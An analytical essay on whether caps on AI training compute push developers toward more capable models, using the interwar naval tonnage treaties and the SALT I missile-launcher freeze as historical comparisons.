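# Compute caps and the pressure to build more capable successors: lessons from arms-control freezes

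## What a cap on size limits and what it leaves free

An arms-control treaty can limit how many missile launchers each side has but still let them fit several warheads to every launcher. Similarly, under a cap on the computation used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, developers can find methods that get more capability out of the same computation. In both cases, the power that worried the drafters can grow without anyone breaking the limit.

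A cap limits how much of something a party may have or do, such as tons of warship, launchers, nuclear tests or arithmetic operations, but leaves open how much each unit can achieve. Rivals who cannot have more units have a motive to want better ones, so a cap might push them towards more capable successors, the systems that replace or surpass their current ones. The same worry now applies to AI, because researchers have begun to draft agreements to cap the computation used in training; *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is one such draft. But the worry could be mistaken, because better units might have arrived without a cap. A cap might even delay them, since engineers often learn to make better things by making more and bigger ones.

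### Units and capability per unit

The bookkeeping fits on one line:

*total capability = counted units × capability per unit*

A cap holds the number of units still. If capability per unit then rises by a tenth in a year, total capability rises by a tenth too, and a regulator who wants to keep the total level has to divide the cap by 1.1 every year. When the counted unit is an operation of AI training, the identity becomes:

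*effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency*

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how much each operation achieves relative to the methods of a chosen base year, and it rises as researchers find better methods and data.

Suppose a cap limits any training run to 10^25 operations. Some years later, researchers have found methods that make each operation as effective as four were when the cap took effect. A developer who obeys the cap now has 4 × 10^25 effective operations. To offset that gain, the regulator would have to cut the cap to 2.5 × 10^24.

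"The work of four" means that a developer using the base-year methods in the example would need 4 × 10^25 operations to match the new model. This follows Hernandez and Brown (2020), who defined effective compute in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* as how much more computation the old methods would need, when scaled up, to reach current capability. *GATE* (2025), a model by the research group Epoch AI of how AI could automate the economy, treats efficiency as the number of effective operations that one raw operation is worth.

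Effective compute is still one step away from capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, connect the two with an equation:

*C = k ln F + b*

*C* is a model's capability, estimated from its scores on many tests, and *F* is its training compute. *b* is the quality of the algorithms, and *k* is how much capability a proportional increase in compute adds. The right-hand side equals *k* ln(*F* × e^(*b*/*k*)), where the expression in brackets is training compute times an efficiency factor. This is effective compute, up to the choice of base year. So if a cap holds *F* fixed, capability still rises whenever *b* does. Because of the logarithm, quadrupling effective compute adds *k* ln 4 to capability wherever the developer starts, but it does not make a model four times as capable in any ordinary sense. Missiles raise a similar difficulty, since three small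 warheads may do more or less damage than one large one.

An identity like this is true by definition, so it isn't evidence about causes. It also makes the two factors look independent when they may not be. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measure a new method's advantage by how much less compute it needs to match an old method, and they let that advantage vary with the size of the training run. In their experiments on small models, most improvements had the same advantage at every size. The transformer, the network design behind most current models, was an exception, and its advantage over an older design grew with the size of the run. A cap on training compute would therefore also limit the gains from an improvement like the transformer.

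### How a frontier model comes into being

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. It is built on a neural network, a large web of simple processing nodes whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers pretrain the network by feeding it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model". Researchers track the base model's quality by its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. Perplexity is another way to express the same quantity.

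In post-training, which comes next, developers train the base model further on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant, and Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Kaplan's counterpart Jakub Pachocki summarizes the whole process as building a large computer, using it to pretrain a model, and then drawing out the model's latent abilities. Pachocki adds that step-by-step reasoning drastically raises capability without changing perplexity. Considerable gains can therefore come after pretraining.

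Training the finished model takes only part of a laboratory's computation. Researchers also test ideas on trial runs. Many of these produce nothing useful, but this experiment compute is where better methods come from. Running the finished model, called inference, also takes computation, and reasoning models use more of it because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. *GATE* includes a trade-off between training and inference, in which a model with a smaller training run can match one with a larger run by using more computation at inference. But no amount of extra inference can make up for training that was far too small for the task.

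The comparison with launchers is looser here because a second launcher costs roughly as much as the first, whereas a developer can copy a trained model's weights onto as many machines as it can pay to run. A cap on training limits the best model a developer can make but not the number of copies it runs. As Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains, OpenAI has to use the same stock of chips for large training runs, experiments and users. A developer in the same position that has reached the cap on training can move its spare chips to experiments and users. This shift of effort from what a rule caps to what it does not cap is called substitution.

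### Operations, and operations per second

FLOP and FLOP/s look almost alike but measure different things. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the number of FLOP measures how much arithmetic a training run took. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures hardware capacity, meaning how fast a set of chips can work. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) compare the number of operations to the distance a car has travelled and the rate to its speed. One H100, a chip that Nvidia makes for AI work, performs about 10^15 operations per second. Sixteen H100s running at that rate for a week, or roughly 600,000 seconds, perform about 10^22 operations, the same number as eight running for two weeks.

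Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, distinguishes a cap on hardware capacity from a cap on the total operations an actor may use in a given period, such as a month. A hardware cap doesn't limit running time, so a developer can make up for having fewer chips by running them longer. A monthly cap on operations prevents this, and it counts experiments and final training runs toward the same limit. A cap on each training run is looser than a monthly cap because it doesn't limit the number of runs. None of these rules limits algorithmic efficiency.

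The effect of a cap also depends on which operations count toward the total. Pistillo and colleagues note that estimates of training compute typically cover only the final pretraining run, leaving out earlier test runs and all post-training. The European Union's AI Act uses a wider definition that includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. A cap with the narrow definition would not limit reinforcement learning, so a developer could move as much work there as proved useful.

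### Caps and reporting thresholds

Many rules that mention a number of operations set a reporting threshold, not a cap. A developer may still build a model above the threshold but takes on duties, such as notifying a government, testing the model for dangerous abilities or monitoring incidents. Pistillo and colleagues defend thresholds as a way to pick out which models deserve scrutiny, and they recommend a mechanism for updating the number.

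*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes monitoring training runs above 10^22 FLOP and prohibiting them from 10^24 FLOP. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, in an attempt to limit both training compute and algorithmic efficiency.

Rising efficiency weakens both reporting thresholds and caps. A model that would once have triggered a report falls below the threshold, so the government learns less, while a model that a cap would once have ruled out becomes lawful to build. A developer that badly wants a larger model can cross a reporting threshold if it accepts some paperwork and tests. It cannot lawfully exceed a cap, so if it still wants a more capable model, it has to improve the factors the cap leaves free. How companies behave near a reporting threshold is therefore weak evidence of how they would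 behave under a cap.

### Three questions about any cap

The claim that "the cap drove them to build better ones" has several parts, and some can be true when others are false. In any case, we can ask whether the cap was binding, whether capability per unit would have risen without it, and whether the cap sped up or slowed that rise.

A cap constrains a party when it is lower than what the party would otherwise have built. A developer that plans a run of 5 × 10^25 operations has no reason to change anything when a limit of 10^26 comes into force, and what it invents in the following years can't be attributed to that limit. A freeze sets the cap at the level that exists when the parties agree, so it constrains a party that was still expanding but may not affect one that had already stopped. The useful evidence for telling these cases apart is mostly building plans, budgets and cancelled orders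 from before the agreement.

Units may improve under a binding cap for reasons other than the cap. Engineers improve weapons and software even without limits, and algorithmic efficiency in AI has risen while developers have been free to use as much compute as they could buy. Measuring this background rise takes some care because new methods and larger training runs tend to arrive together. Ho and colleagues separate the two by using families of models that share one training recipe and differ in size. Because the algorithms are the same within a family, the differences in capability give *k*, the return to compute. They then count any improvement in newer models that compute cannot explain as algorithmic progress. This gives the rate of improvement without a cap, and a historian would want the same baseline for warships or missiles before attributing their improvement to a treaty.

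The question about the rate is harder to answer because it depends on what would have happened without the cap. If capability per unit triples in the five years after a cap, the cap sped up progress if capability would otherwise have doubled, but slowed it if capability would otherwise have quadrupled. More detail about those five years won't settle which it was.

A cap on compute could speed up the development of new methods, as money and talent move to the factor that remains free. It could also slow that development, at least in AI, because new methods need experiments and some methods pay off only in large runs. The net effect is hard to measure, as Barnett's work shows. He counted how many past innovations researchers could have developed within various limits on compute, but the researchers behind those innovations had worked under no such limits. His count does not model how they would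 have adapted, and he thinks it plausible that strict caps would steer them towards methods that need less compute to develop and use.

Even if a cap on the number of units speeds up improvement in each unit, it may still prevent most of the growth in total capability. For example, if the number of units would have grown fivefold without a cap and capability per unit would have doubled, the total would have risen tenfold. If the cap holds the number of units constant and capability per unit triples, the total also triples, which leaves it at less than a third of what it would have been. Capability per unit would have to rise more than tenfold for the total to be larger with the cap than without it. People who object to a cap because it encourages better designs often leave out this calculation.

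Nobody can observe what would have happened without the cap, so investigators estimate it from other evidence. They can extend the trend from before the agreement, assuming it would have continued. They can also look at a rival or a class of equipment that the cap did not cover, though rivals copy each other, and when one side develops a design under a cap, the other soon adopts it. Designers' own papers can help as well, when they record why somebody chose a bigger gun or a cheaper training method. For AI, Gundlach and colleagues show that when improvements depend on scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older algorithm serves as the baseline. The same series of models can show exponential progress against one baseline and none against another. A comparison between capped and uncapped progress therefore has to use the same baseline for both and state the size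 of training run at which it holds.

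## Warships under tonnage limits, 1922 to 1936

From 1922 to 1936 the world's largest navies built their warships under limits on displacement, a ship's weight in tons. This period is a good test of how a cap affects quality, because negotiators tried several kinds of cap in turn on the same navies. The ships' guns, speed and armour are also on record, which shows how each navy used its tonnage.

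The limits began with a conference that the United States called in Washington in November 1921. According to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), the United States and Japan were building large battle fleets, and the First World War had left Britain too poor to outbuild them as it had outbuilt Germany.

### What the treaties limited

Five powers signed the Washington Treaty in February 1922. The full text is in ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). The treaty defined a capital ship, in practice a battleship or battlecruiser, as any new warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun of more than 8 inches in calibre. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons of capital ships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry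 guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, none of the five could start building one until November 1931.

Aircraft carriers, then a novelty, had their own total tonnage limits: 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 81,000 for Japan, and 60,000 each for France and Italy. One carrier could displace up to 27,000 tons, but each navy could have two of up to 33,000 tons and could build them on hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap. Every other warship had to stay within 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but a navy could build as many as it liked. Naval Gazing attributes the lack of a limit on numbers to the British, who believed they needed 70 cruisers to police their empire.

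The treaty combined a total cap, which limits the total tonnage of a class, with a unit cap, which limits the tonnage of each ship. Both caps applied to capital ships and carriers, but only the unit cap applied to cruisers.

In April 1930 the powers signed a second treaty in London (text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). It extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936 and capped the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines in the three largest navies. It also classed cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches as heavy and the rest as light, and allowed the United States eighteen heavy cruisers, Britain fifteen and Japan twelve.

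Japan left the next conference in January 1936, and the treaty that the others signed, reprinted in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, dropped the limits on total tonnage. It still limited individual ships to 35,000 tons for battleships, 23,000 for carriers and 8,000 for light cruisers. It also lowered the maximum battleship gun size to 14 inches, on condition that the other Washington powers agreed by April 1937. Japan did not agree, and the limit went back to 16 inches. Signatories had to give each other four months' notice, with the ship's particulars, before laying a keel.

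### Standard displacement

A ship's weight changes with the fuel and ammunition it carries, so a tonnage limit has to specify what is on board when the weight is measured. One option was to count some fraction of a full load of fuel, water and ammunition. According to Naval Gazing, the American delegates objected because their ships had to cross the Pacific. Under that rule, an Italian cruiser that never left the Mediterranean could use tonnage for guns and armour that an American cruiser would need for oil.

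The compromise was "standard displacement", the weight of a ship complete with crew, ammunition, stores and provisions but "without fuel or reserve feed water" (fresh water for the boilers). No ship went to sea in that condition. Fuel no longer counted toward the cap, but the larger hull needed to hold it did, so a long-range ship remained at some disadvantage.

Lawyers and designers could also exploit the definition, because it counted only what a navy intended to carry in war. The author and readers give examples in the comments under the Naval Gazing article. The US Navy supposedly listed half the ammunition space on one cruiser class as an emergency reserve. Another trick was to leave a hull's anti-torpedo compartments, which were designed to hold liquid, empty most of the time. These are enthusiasts' anecdotes, but the article itself documents a larger case. The American carriers *Lexington*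 and *Saratoga* each displaced about 36,000 tons, 3,000 over the limit. The navy justified the excess by a clause that let old ships gain 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack.

Ships completed before the treaty kept the tonnage their governments had assigned them under older national systems, so comparisons of guns per ton before and after 1922 mix different measures of tonnage.

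### Getting more out of ten thousand tons

The weights of a warship's hull, engines, armour, guns and equipment add up to its displacement. When that total is fixed, designers can use any weight they save on one part for another, but if they can't save enough, they have to give something up.

Preliminary plans for the first American treaty cruisers illustrate the second case. The plan in Shipscribe's *Light Cruiser ... "Sketch A"*, from November 1923, put twelve 8-inch guns and a speed of 34 knots into a 620-foot hull. It had almost no armour but still proved too heavy and too costly. By about January 1925, the navy's construction bureau was illustrating what economy would require. The plan in Shipscribe's *Light Cruiser ... Design # 8* cut the ship to nine guns, 32.8 knots and 600 feet. The *Pensacola* class, which the navy built from these studies, had ten guns.

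Designers and builders made real weight savings in several ways. Oil-fired boilers and geared turbines gave more power for their weight than older machinery. Welding made hulls lighter because the plates could meet edge to edge instead of overlapping, as riveted plates must. An American newspaper report kept by Utah Digital Newspapers describes builders of treaty cruisers using more electric welding than ever before, using aluminium where they could, and earning bonuses for each ton they saved. In Japan, the designer Yuzuru Hiraga made side armour part of the ship's load-bearing structure, so the same steel both protected and strengthened the hull.

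Gun arrangement also mattered. Britain's wartime *Hawkins* class, the model for the 10,000-ton limit, carried seven single guns, only six of which could fire to one side. The treaty cruisers had two or three guns in each turret and all their turrets on the centreline, so every gun could fire to either side. *Nelson*, one of two battleships Britain was allowed to build during the holiday, had all nine of its 16-inch guns forward of the funnel, so a shorter length of thick armour could cover them. It was also about eight knots slower than the battlecruiser *Hood*, so part of what looks like better design under the cap was a decision to accept a lower speed.

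Three heavy cruisers that entered service between 1928 and 1930 show how differently navies used the same allowance.

| | *Kent* (Britain) | *Pensacola* (United States) | *Myōkō* (Japan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual standard displacement, tons | about 9,850 | about 9,100 | about 11,000 |
| Main guns, about 8-inch | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Engine power, horsepower | 80,000 | 107,000 | 130,000 |
| Speed, knots | 31.5 | 32.5 | 35.5 |
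| Side armour, inches | about 1 | 2.5 to 4 | 4 |
| Guns per 1,000 tons | 0.81 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| Horsepower per ton | 8.1 | 11.8 | 11.8 |

*Myōkō* had the strongest specifications of the three, but it was also the largest and well over the limit. Per ton of actual weight, the American ship had more guns than *Myōkō* and the same engine power. *Kent* looks poor in the last two rows because Britain wanted a roomy ship that could patrol distant trade routes for months, and those rows don't measure that.

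*Pensacola* also came out about 900 tons under its allowance. According to the newspaper report, this was because designers had set the safety factor too high for fear of breaking the limit, and nobody could add the lost tonnage to the eight finished ships. A strict cap can lead a cautious party to build less than the cap allows.

Navies also put new equipment into old hulls. The Washington Treaty let them add up to 3,000 tons to an existing capital ship for defence against aircraft and submarines, but for most powers it forbade changes to side armour or main guns. Thicker decks against bombs also stopped shells falling steeply from long range, which Naval Gazing thinks the delegates did not notice. A 1927 press report in Papers Past describes the United States modernising six older battleships with torpedo protection, better arrangements for launching aeroplanes and boilers that burned oil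 instead of coal. The cap probably wasn't responsible for all of this work. Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy* points out that navies had always updated their major ships as technology advanced, and that the treaties restricted the practice. However, the building holiday removed the option of replacing the ships instead.

### Ships built to beat their opposite numbers

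Japan's planners had calculated that they needed 70 per cent of American strength to win a war in their own waters, and the treaty gave them 60 per cent in capital ships. They compensated by making each ship better than the foreign ship it would meet. The treaty strengthened this policy but can't have caused it, because the policy was older. In *Kaigun* (1997), the standard English history of the Japanese navy, David Evans and Mark Peattie describe a preference for quality over numbers that went back decades. *Japanese Naval Construction 1919–41* adds that by the end of the navy's formative years its yards were already building warships equal or superior to Western ones. Before the powers signed the treaty, Hiraga had designed the small cruiser *Yūbari*, which carried the broadside of a ship nearly twice its size.

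When the London treaty held Japan to twelve heavy cruisers, a number it had already built or begun, the navy turned to light cruisers. Its *Mogami* class had fifteen 6.1-inch guns and a declared weight of 8,500 tons. The United States answered with the *Brooklyn* class, which also carried fifteen guns, so the limit on calibre led the two navies to compete on the number of guns. The *Mogami*'s designers had planned from the start for larger turrets, and after the treaties lapsed the Japanese navy replaced the fifteen guns with ten 8-inch ones.

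Navies could also gain advantages that used no tonnage, since no treaty limited the quality of torpedoes or the hours crews spent practising at night. Hoffman (1991), a Marine officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy, credits Japan's early surface victories around Guadalcanal to better tactics, training and weapons, and finds no sign that oversized ships affected the outcome.

Germany was not a party to the Washington Treaty. The Treaty of Versailles allowed it six armoured ships, six light cruisers and a few dozen smaller vessels, and limited any new armoured ship to 10,000 tons. The Allies had expected slow ships for coastal defence. The *Deutschland*, which Germany laid down in 1929, had six 11-inch guns, an extensively welded hull, a speed of about 28 knots and diesel engines that gave it a very long range. It had heavier guns than any cruiser fast enough to catch it, and only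 a few of the battleships and battlecruisers with greater firepower were faster. Although the welding saved weight, the ship exceeded its limit by several hundred tons, and its two sister ships did so by more.

Versailles set the same nominal tonnage limit for Germany's largest ships as Washington set for cruisers, but it didn't limit their guns to 8 inches, so Germany built a different kind of warship. France replied with the 26,500-ton battleship *Dunkerque*, which fit easily within its own tonnage allowance. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) recounts that Italy began two larger battleships in 1934 and France began *Richelieu* in 1935. An unusually good German ship built under Versailles had helped restart the building of large ships under the Washington treaty. The 1936 treaty then barred new capital ships of between 10,000 and 17,500 tons until 1943, which ruled out ships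 sized between cruisers and battleships.

### Fewer large ships or more small ones

The limit on the size of each cruiser became the standard size. Navies had been considering a wide range of cruisers, and History of War's *Pensacola Class Cruisers* mentions American studies of ships from 5,000 tons upwards with 5, 6 or 8-inch guns. After 1922 every major navy built to the limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, because a smaller ship would have faced larger ones. The publisher's summary of John Jordan's *Warships After London* (Pen & Sword) describes France and Japan using cruisers and submarines to make up for their inferiority in battleships. By 1927, according to Hoffman, Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction, and the United States had 155,000. Costlow's *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (2022) concludes that agreements typically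 move competition into whatever they leave uncontrolled.

A total cap works differently because a large ship uses up tons that could have gone into another ship. If the total is *T* and each ship displaces *s* tons, the navy can have *T*/*s* ships. Write *v*(*s*) for the fighting value of one ship, and, if values simply add up, the fleet is worth

*T* × *v*(*s*) / *s*

The best ship size is then the one with the most value per ton. If doubling a ship's size less than doubles its value, the navy does better with a larger number of smaller ships, so the cap discourages building large, capable ones.

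*Lexington* and *Saratoga* took up 66,000 tons of the US Navy's 135,000-ton carrier limit. The remaining 69,000 tons was enough for two carriers of the maximum size, with some tonnage left over, or five of 13,800 tons each. The navy chose to begin with the small type and laid down *Ranger*, of about 14,500 tons, in 1931. *Ranger* could carry roughly as many aircraft as *Lexington* on well under half the tonnage, but it was slower and thinly protected, and the navy kept it out of the main Pacific battles. The next two carriers, *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*, were about 20,000 tons each. The navy used the last of its allowance, a little under 15,000 tons, on *Wasp*, a smaller version of *Yorktown* with very little protection against torpedoes, which a Japanese submarine torpedoed and sank in 1942.

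*Ranger* and *Wasp* are good evidence for the effect of a total cap because it explains their size better than anything else does. By Hoffman's count, the United States was still more than 50,000 tons below its carrier limit in 1936, so the cap was not yet restricting total tonnage. It still affected the ships' designs because planners had divided up the allowance in advance.

Submarines also became smaller after 1930. Each of the three navies was allowed 52,700 tons, enough for 26 boats of 2,000 tons or 52 of 1,000. The United States had been building submarines of about 2,700 tons for long Pacific patrols, but it now designed the *Cachalot* class at about 1,100. Britain likewise designed light cruisers of little more than 5,000 tons so that it could build more of them.

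The trade-off between the number and strength of cruisers was an old problem in naval thinking. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) quotes the strategist Julian Corbett, who had observed twenty years earlier that the more numerous a navy's cruisers are, the weaker each will be. The London treaty let the United States trade strength for numbers at a fixed rate. In place of each of its last three heavy cruisers, it could build 15,166 tons of light cruisers, about 50 percent more than the tonnage it gave up.

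### What overloading cost

Designers who wanted more weapons on a fixed displacement could make room for them through better engineering or by reducing the ship's safety margins in stability and hull strength. The Japanese navy did a good deal of both, and within eighteen months it learned how much it had relied on reducing those margins.

The London treaty exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less, so Japan built torpedo boats just below that line. Ships of the *Chidori* class were designed to weigh 535 tons and carried three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes, half the guns of a large destroyer on about a third of the tonnage. On 12 March 1934 one of them, *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm near the naval base at Sasebo, and about a hundred men died. Investigators found that the ship was top-heavy. The navy then checked its other recent designs and found similar faults in many. It put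 lighter guns and fewer torpedo tubes on *Tomozuru*'s sisters and added ballast. Its new 1,400-ton destroyers, which had nearly the armament of earlier 1,700-ton ones, lost a third of their torpedo tubes and gained several hundred tons.

On 26 September 1935, Japan's Fourth Fleet ran into a typhoon during manoeuvres. The sea tore the bows off two large destroyers and damaged many other ships, and more than fifty men died. This time the weakness was in the hulls. The navy suspected welding, one of the techniques that had made the ships so light, and went back to riveting the parts that bore the most strain. The newly completed cruiser *Mogami* also needed strengthening.

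The Washington Treaty defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count toward a country's carrier total. Japan laid down the small carrier *Ryūjō* in 1929 to stay under that limit, and its designers added a second hangar to make so small a ship worth having. The London treaty closed the loophole the following year by counting carriers of any size, so *Ryūjō* counted against Japan's allowance after all. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, a history for the US Navy, note that design flaws then forced a series of modifications to improve the ship's stability and seaworthiness.

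The cap was only partly to blame. Other navies built stable ships under the same limits, and the General Staff in Tokyo had asked for more weapons than its designers thought wise. But some of the remarkable fighting power per ton of Japan's ships around 1933 came from cutting safety margins, and the ships lost it when engineers restored those margins.

Fraud inflated the figures further. Hoffman reports that Japan understated the displacement of its new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons, and Naval Gazing's 2018 article calls the *Mogami* class probably the worst offender. If a ship declared at 10,000 tons really weighs 13,000, dividing its guns by the declared figure overstates its efficiency by 30 per cent.

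Navies could cheat only so much, however, because rivals could photograph a ship and estimate its length and beam. A 2019 Naval Gazing article gives a rough guess of perhaps 30 per cent for the extra weight a navy could hide. It adds that it was better to face a cruiser declared at 10,000 tons that actually displaced 12,000 than an openly declared 20,000-ton cruiser with 10-inch guns.

### Did the treaties drive innovation?

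Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote the US Navy's best-known history of the Second World War, thought the treaties had left the fleet unready. The historian John Kuehn disagrees. In an interview about his book *Agents of Innovation* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2009), he calls it a myth that the Washington Treaty was uniformly bad for naval innovation. His evidence comes from the General Board, the panel of senior officers that decided what American ships should be able to do. The board worked on rebuilding battleships, on floating dry docks and on a "flying-deck cruiser", half cruiser and half carrier. Kuehn argues that such work came about "in part because of the constraints".

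Kuehn's argument is better than most of its kind because it specifies a mechanism. Article XIX of the treaty froze fortifications and naval bases across much of the western Pacific. A fleet that could not count on a developed base in the Philippines had to bring its own repair facilities and sail further without help, and the General Board planned accordingly. But because Article XIX restricted bases rather than tonnage, it is good evidence that a prohibition can redirect engineers and little evidence about whether a limit on tons made each ton improve faster.

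The aircraft carrier is the usual example for tonnage limits. Somogyi and Blanton point out that in 1922 the battleship quotas were nearly full and the carrier quotas nearly empty, so a navy that wanted a large new ship could build only a carrier. The United States and Japan each had battlecruiser hulls they would otherwise have had to scrap, and the Americans turned theirs into *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Hoffman argues that these two forerunners of the wartime fleet carriers existed only because of the treaty, since the admirals would otherwise have bought more of the ships they already had. He cites the navies' own budget requests. The General Board ranked battleship modernisation first and carriers last, and in 1934, when the limits were soon to end, the navy's programme had seven battleships and one carrier.

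That is about as close as history comes to direct evidence of a counterfactual, but it concerns only the number and timing of carriers. Navies were already developing the carrier before the Washington Treaty. Britain had laid down *Hermes*, its first ship designed as a carrier, in 1918, Japan's *Hōshō* was well advanced, and the treaty had to provide for carriers "in existence or building" when the conference opened. The treaties did not limit the aircraft that made carriers dangerous, and these improved throughout the period. *Interwar Innovation in Three Navies* (Hone and Mandeles, 1987) accordingly treats new technology and the limits imposed by treaties and budgets as two separate challenges that the British, Japanese and American navies faced at once.

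The three navies also responded differently. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* observes that they had similar opportunities in aviation, but the Americans and Japanese embraced carriers while the Royal Navy lost its early lead. Britain had the same tonnage limit as the United States, so the treaty alone was not enough to produce innovation. The historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, concludes that the limits reinforced conservatism in Britain and narrowed Japanese thinking to a single decisive battle. He finds that they encouraged a spirit of innovation only among American admirals, and he credits this to treaty and budget limits together.

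Budgets seriously complicate this history, because Hoffman and Naval Gazing both conclude that neither the American nor the British fleet would have been much larger without the treaty limits. Congress had rejected President Wilson's 1919 expansion plan before any treaty existed, and Hoffman shows that from 1923 to 1932 it authorised fewer ships than the treaties allowed. The British cabinet had decided in August 1919 to stop construction. For these two navies, the caps constrained which kinds of ship they built far more than how much they built, and American designers would have had to make do with little even without the treaties. Japan was the power most likely to have built more, but even its battleship plans were beyond its means, since by Naval Gazing's figures its economy was only 18 per cent the size of America's.

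After fifteen years of learning to save weight, the Japanese and American navies built bigger ships once the limits ended, which suggests that the limits had been holding individual ships back. Somogyi and Blanton describe *Shōkaku* and *Zuikaku*, the 25,000-ton carriers that Japan laid down in 1937 and 1938, as successful because their designers no longer had to fit them into an allowance and could balance aircraft, speed and protection. The Americans followed with the still larger *Essex* class. Japan also began *Yamato*, a battleship far above the old 35,000-ton limit, with 18-inch guns.

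## The freeze on missile launchers and the rise of multiple warheads

Under the naval treaties, a bigger ship used up more of a navy's tonnage allowance. The first agreement to limit long-range nuclear missiles instead counted each launcher as one, regardless of the size of its missile or the number of warheads the missile carried. American officials had originally proposed something stricter.

### Johnson's proposal of 1964

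On 21 January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union explore a verified freeze on the "numbers and characteristics" of their strategic nuclear vehicles, meaning the missiles and bombers that could reach the other country and the weapons designed to shoot them down. Such a freeze would have fixed both the number of units and the capability of each one.

In its history of the Johnson years, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recounts that senior officials argued over every point of the freeze plan and never settled how many inspections to ask for or what quotas to set for producing and testing missiles. Soviet diplomats complained that the inspections were excessive and that the plan left out shorter-range missiles. They also had a simpler reason to refuse, since the United States was well ahead and a freeze would have preserved its lead.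 In July, a British minister told Parliament that the Russians still would not accept the proposal (Hansard, 1964).

Johnson repeated the offer in his 1966 *Message to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee on Its Reconvening in Geneva* (The American Presidency Project) and added that cuts might follow. But the idea of freezing missile characteristics was fading. A document in the National Security Archive describes the American position of 1967 and 1968 as a levelling-off of missile launchers. *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara* (Office of the Historian) helps explain the change. It discusses a draft freeze that would have set no limit on missile characteristics as such, because American intelligence could not detect the changes that improved a missile's performance. The Joint Chiefs also wanted characteristics left free because they feared a Soviet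 technological surprise, and they insisted that any freeze permit research, development and prototype testing.

The negotiators ended up counting what they could verify, such as missile silos, which satellites could photograph. Satellites could not see a better guidance system inside a silo.

### What SALT I froze

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up with the United States. On 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements, known together as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against incoming missiles. The Interim Agreement froze offensive missile launchers for five years (*Interim Agreement*, 1972, reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists).

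Neither side could start building more fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), the land-based missiles that can reach the other country. The agreement gave no figure for these, but the United States had 1,054 and the Soviet Union had about 1,600, counting those under construction. For missiles on submarines, the starting levels were 656 American launchers and 740 Soviet ones. These could rise to 710 and 950 if a side dismantled an equal number of older launchers. The agreement did not limit bombers or mobile ICBMs.

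Article IV then permitted "modernization and replacement" of the missiles and launchers. The U.S. Department of Defense's *SALT II*, an official history, notes that the agreement limited neither warheads nor the improvement of existing weapons. *The SALT Process*, an essay on the negotiations, complains more bluntly that a launcher for a land-based missile "is a hole in the ground" and that it is the warheads that kill people.

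The United States accepted fewer launchers because it had more warheads, more accurate missiles and more bombers. Congress was uneasy about this and, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, asked the president to make sure that a later treaty did not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union.

### Several warheads on one missile

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and sends each to its own target. The main rocket stages lift a small manoeuvring platform called the bus. The bus points itself, releases one warhead, slightly changes its speed and direction, and releases the next. Some older missiles also carried several warheads but scattered them around a single target.

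Throw-weight is the weight a missile can send towards its targets after the main stages burn out, including the warheads, the bus and any decoys. Designers can put more warheads on a launcher by dividing the same throw-weight among more and smaller warheads, or by building a missile with more throw-weight.

MIRVs changed the arithmetic of a surprise attack. Suppose an attacker needs *k* warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo, and each of its missiles carries *m* warheads. Then each missile it fires can destroy

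*m* / *k*

silos. If *k* is two and every missile has one warhead, the attacker has to spend two missiles to destroy one, and it disarms itself faster than its enemy. With six warheads per missile, it destroys three silos for each missile it fires, and each of those silos may hold several warheads of its own. Equal numbers of launchers no longer protect either side, because whoever fires first gains so much.

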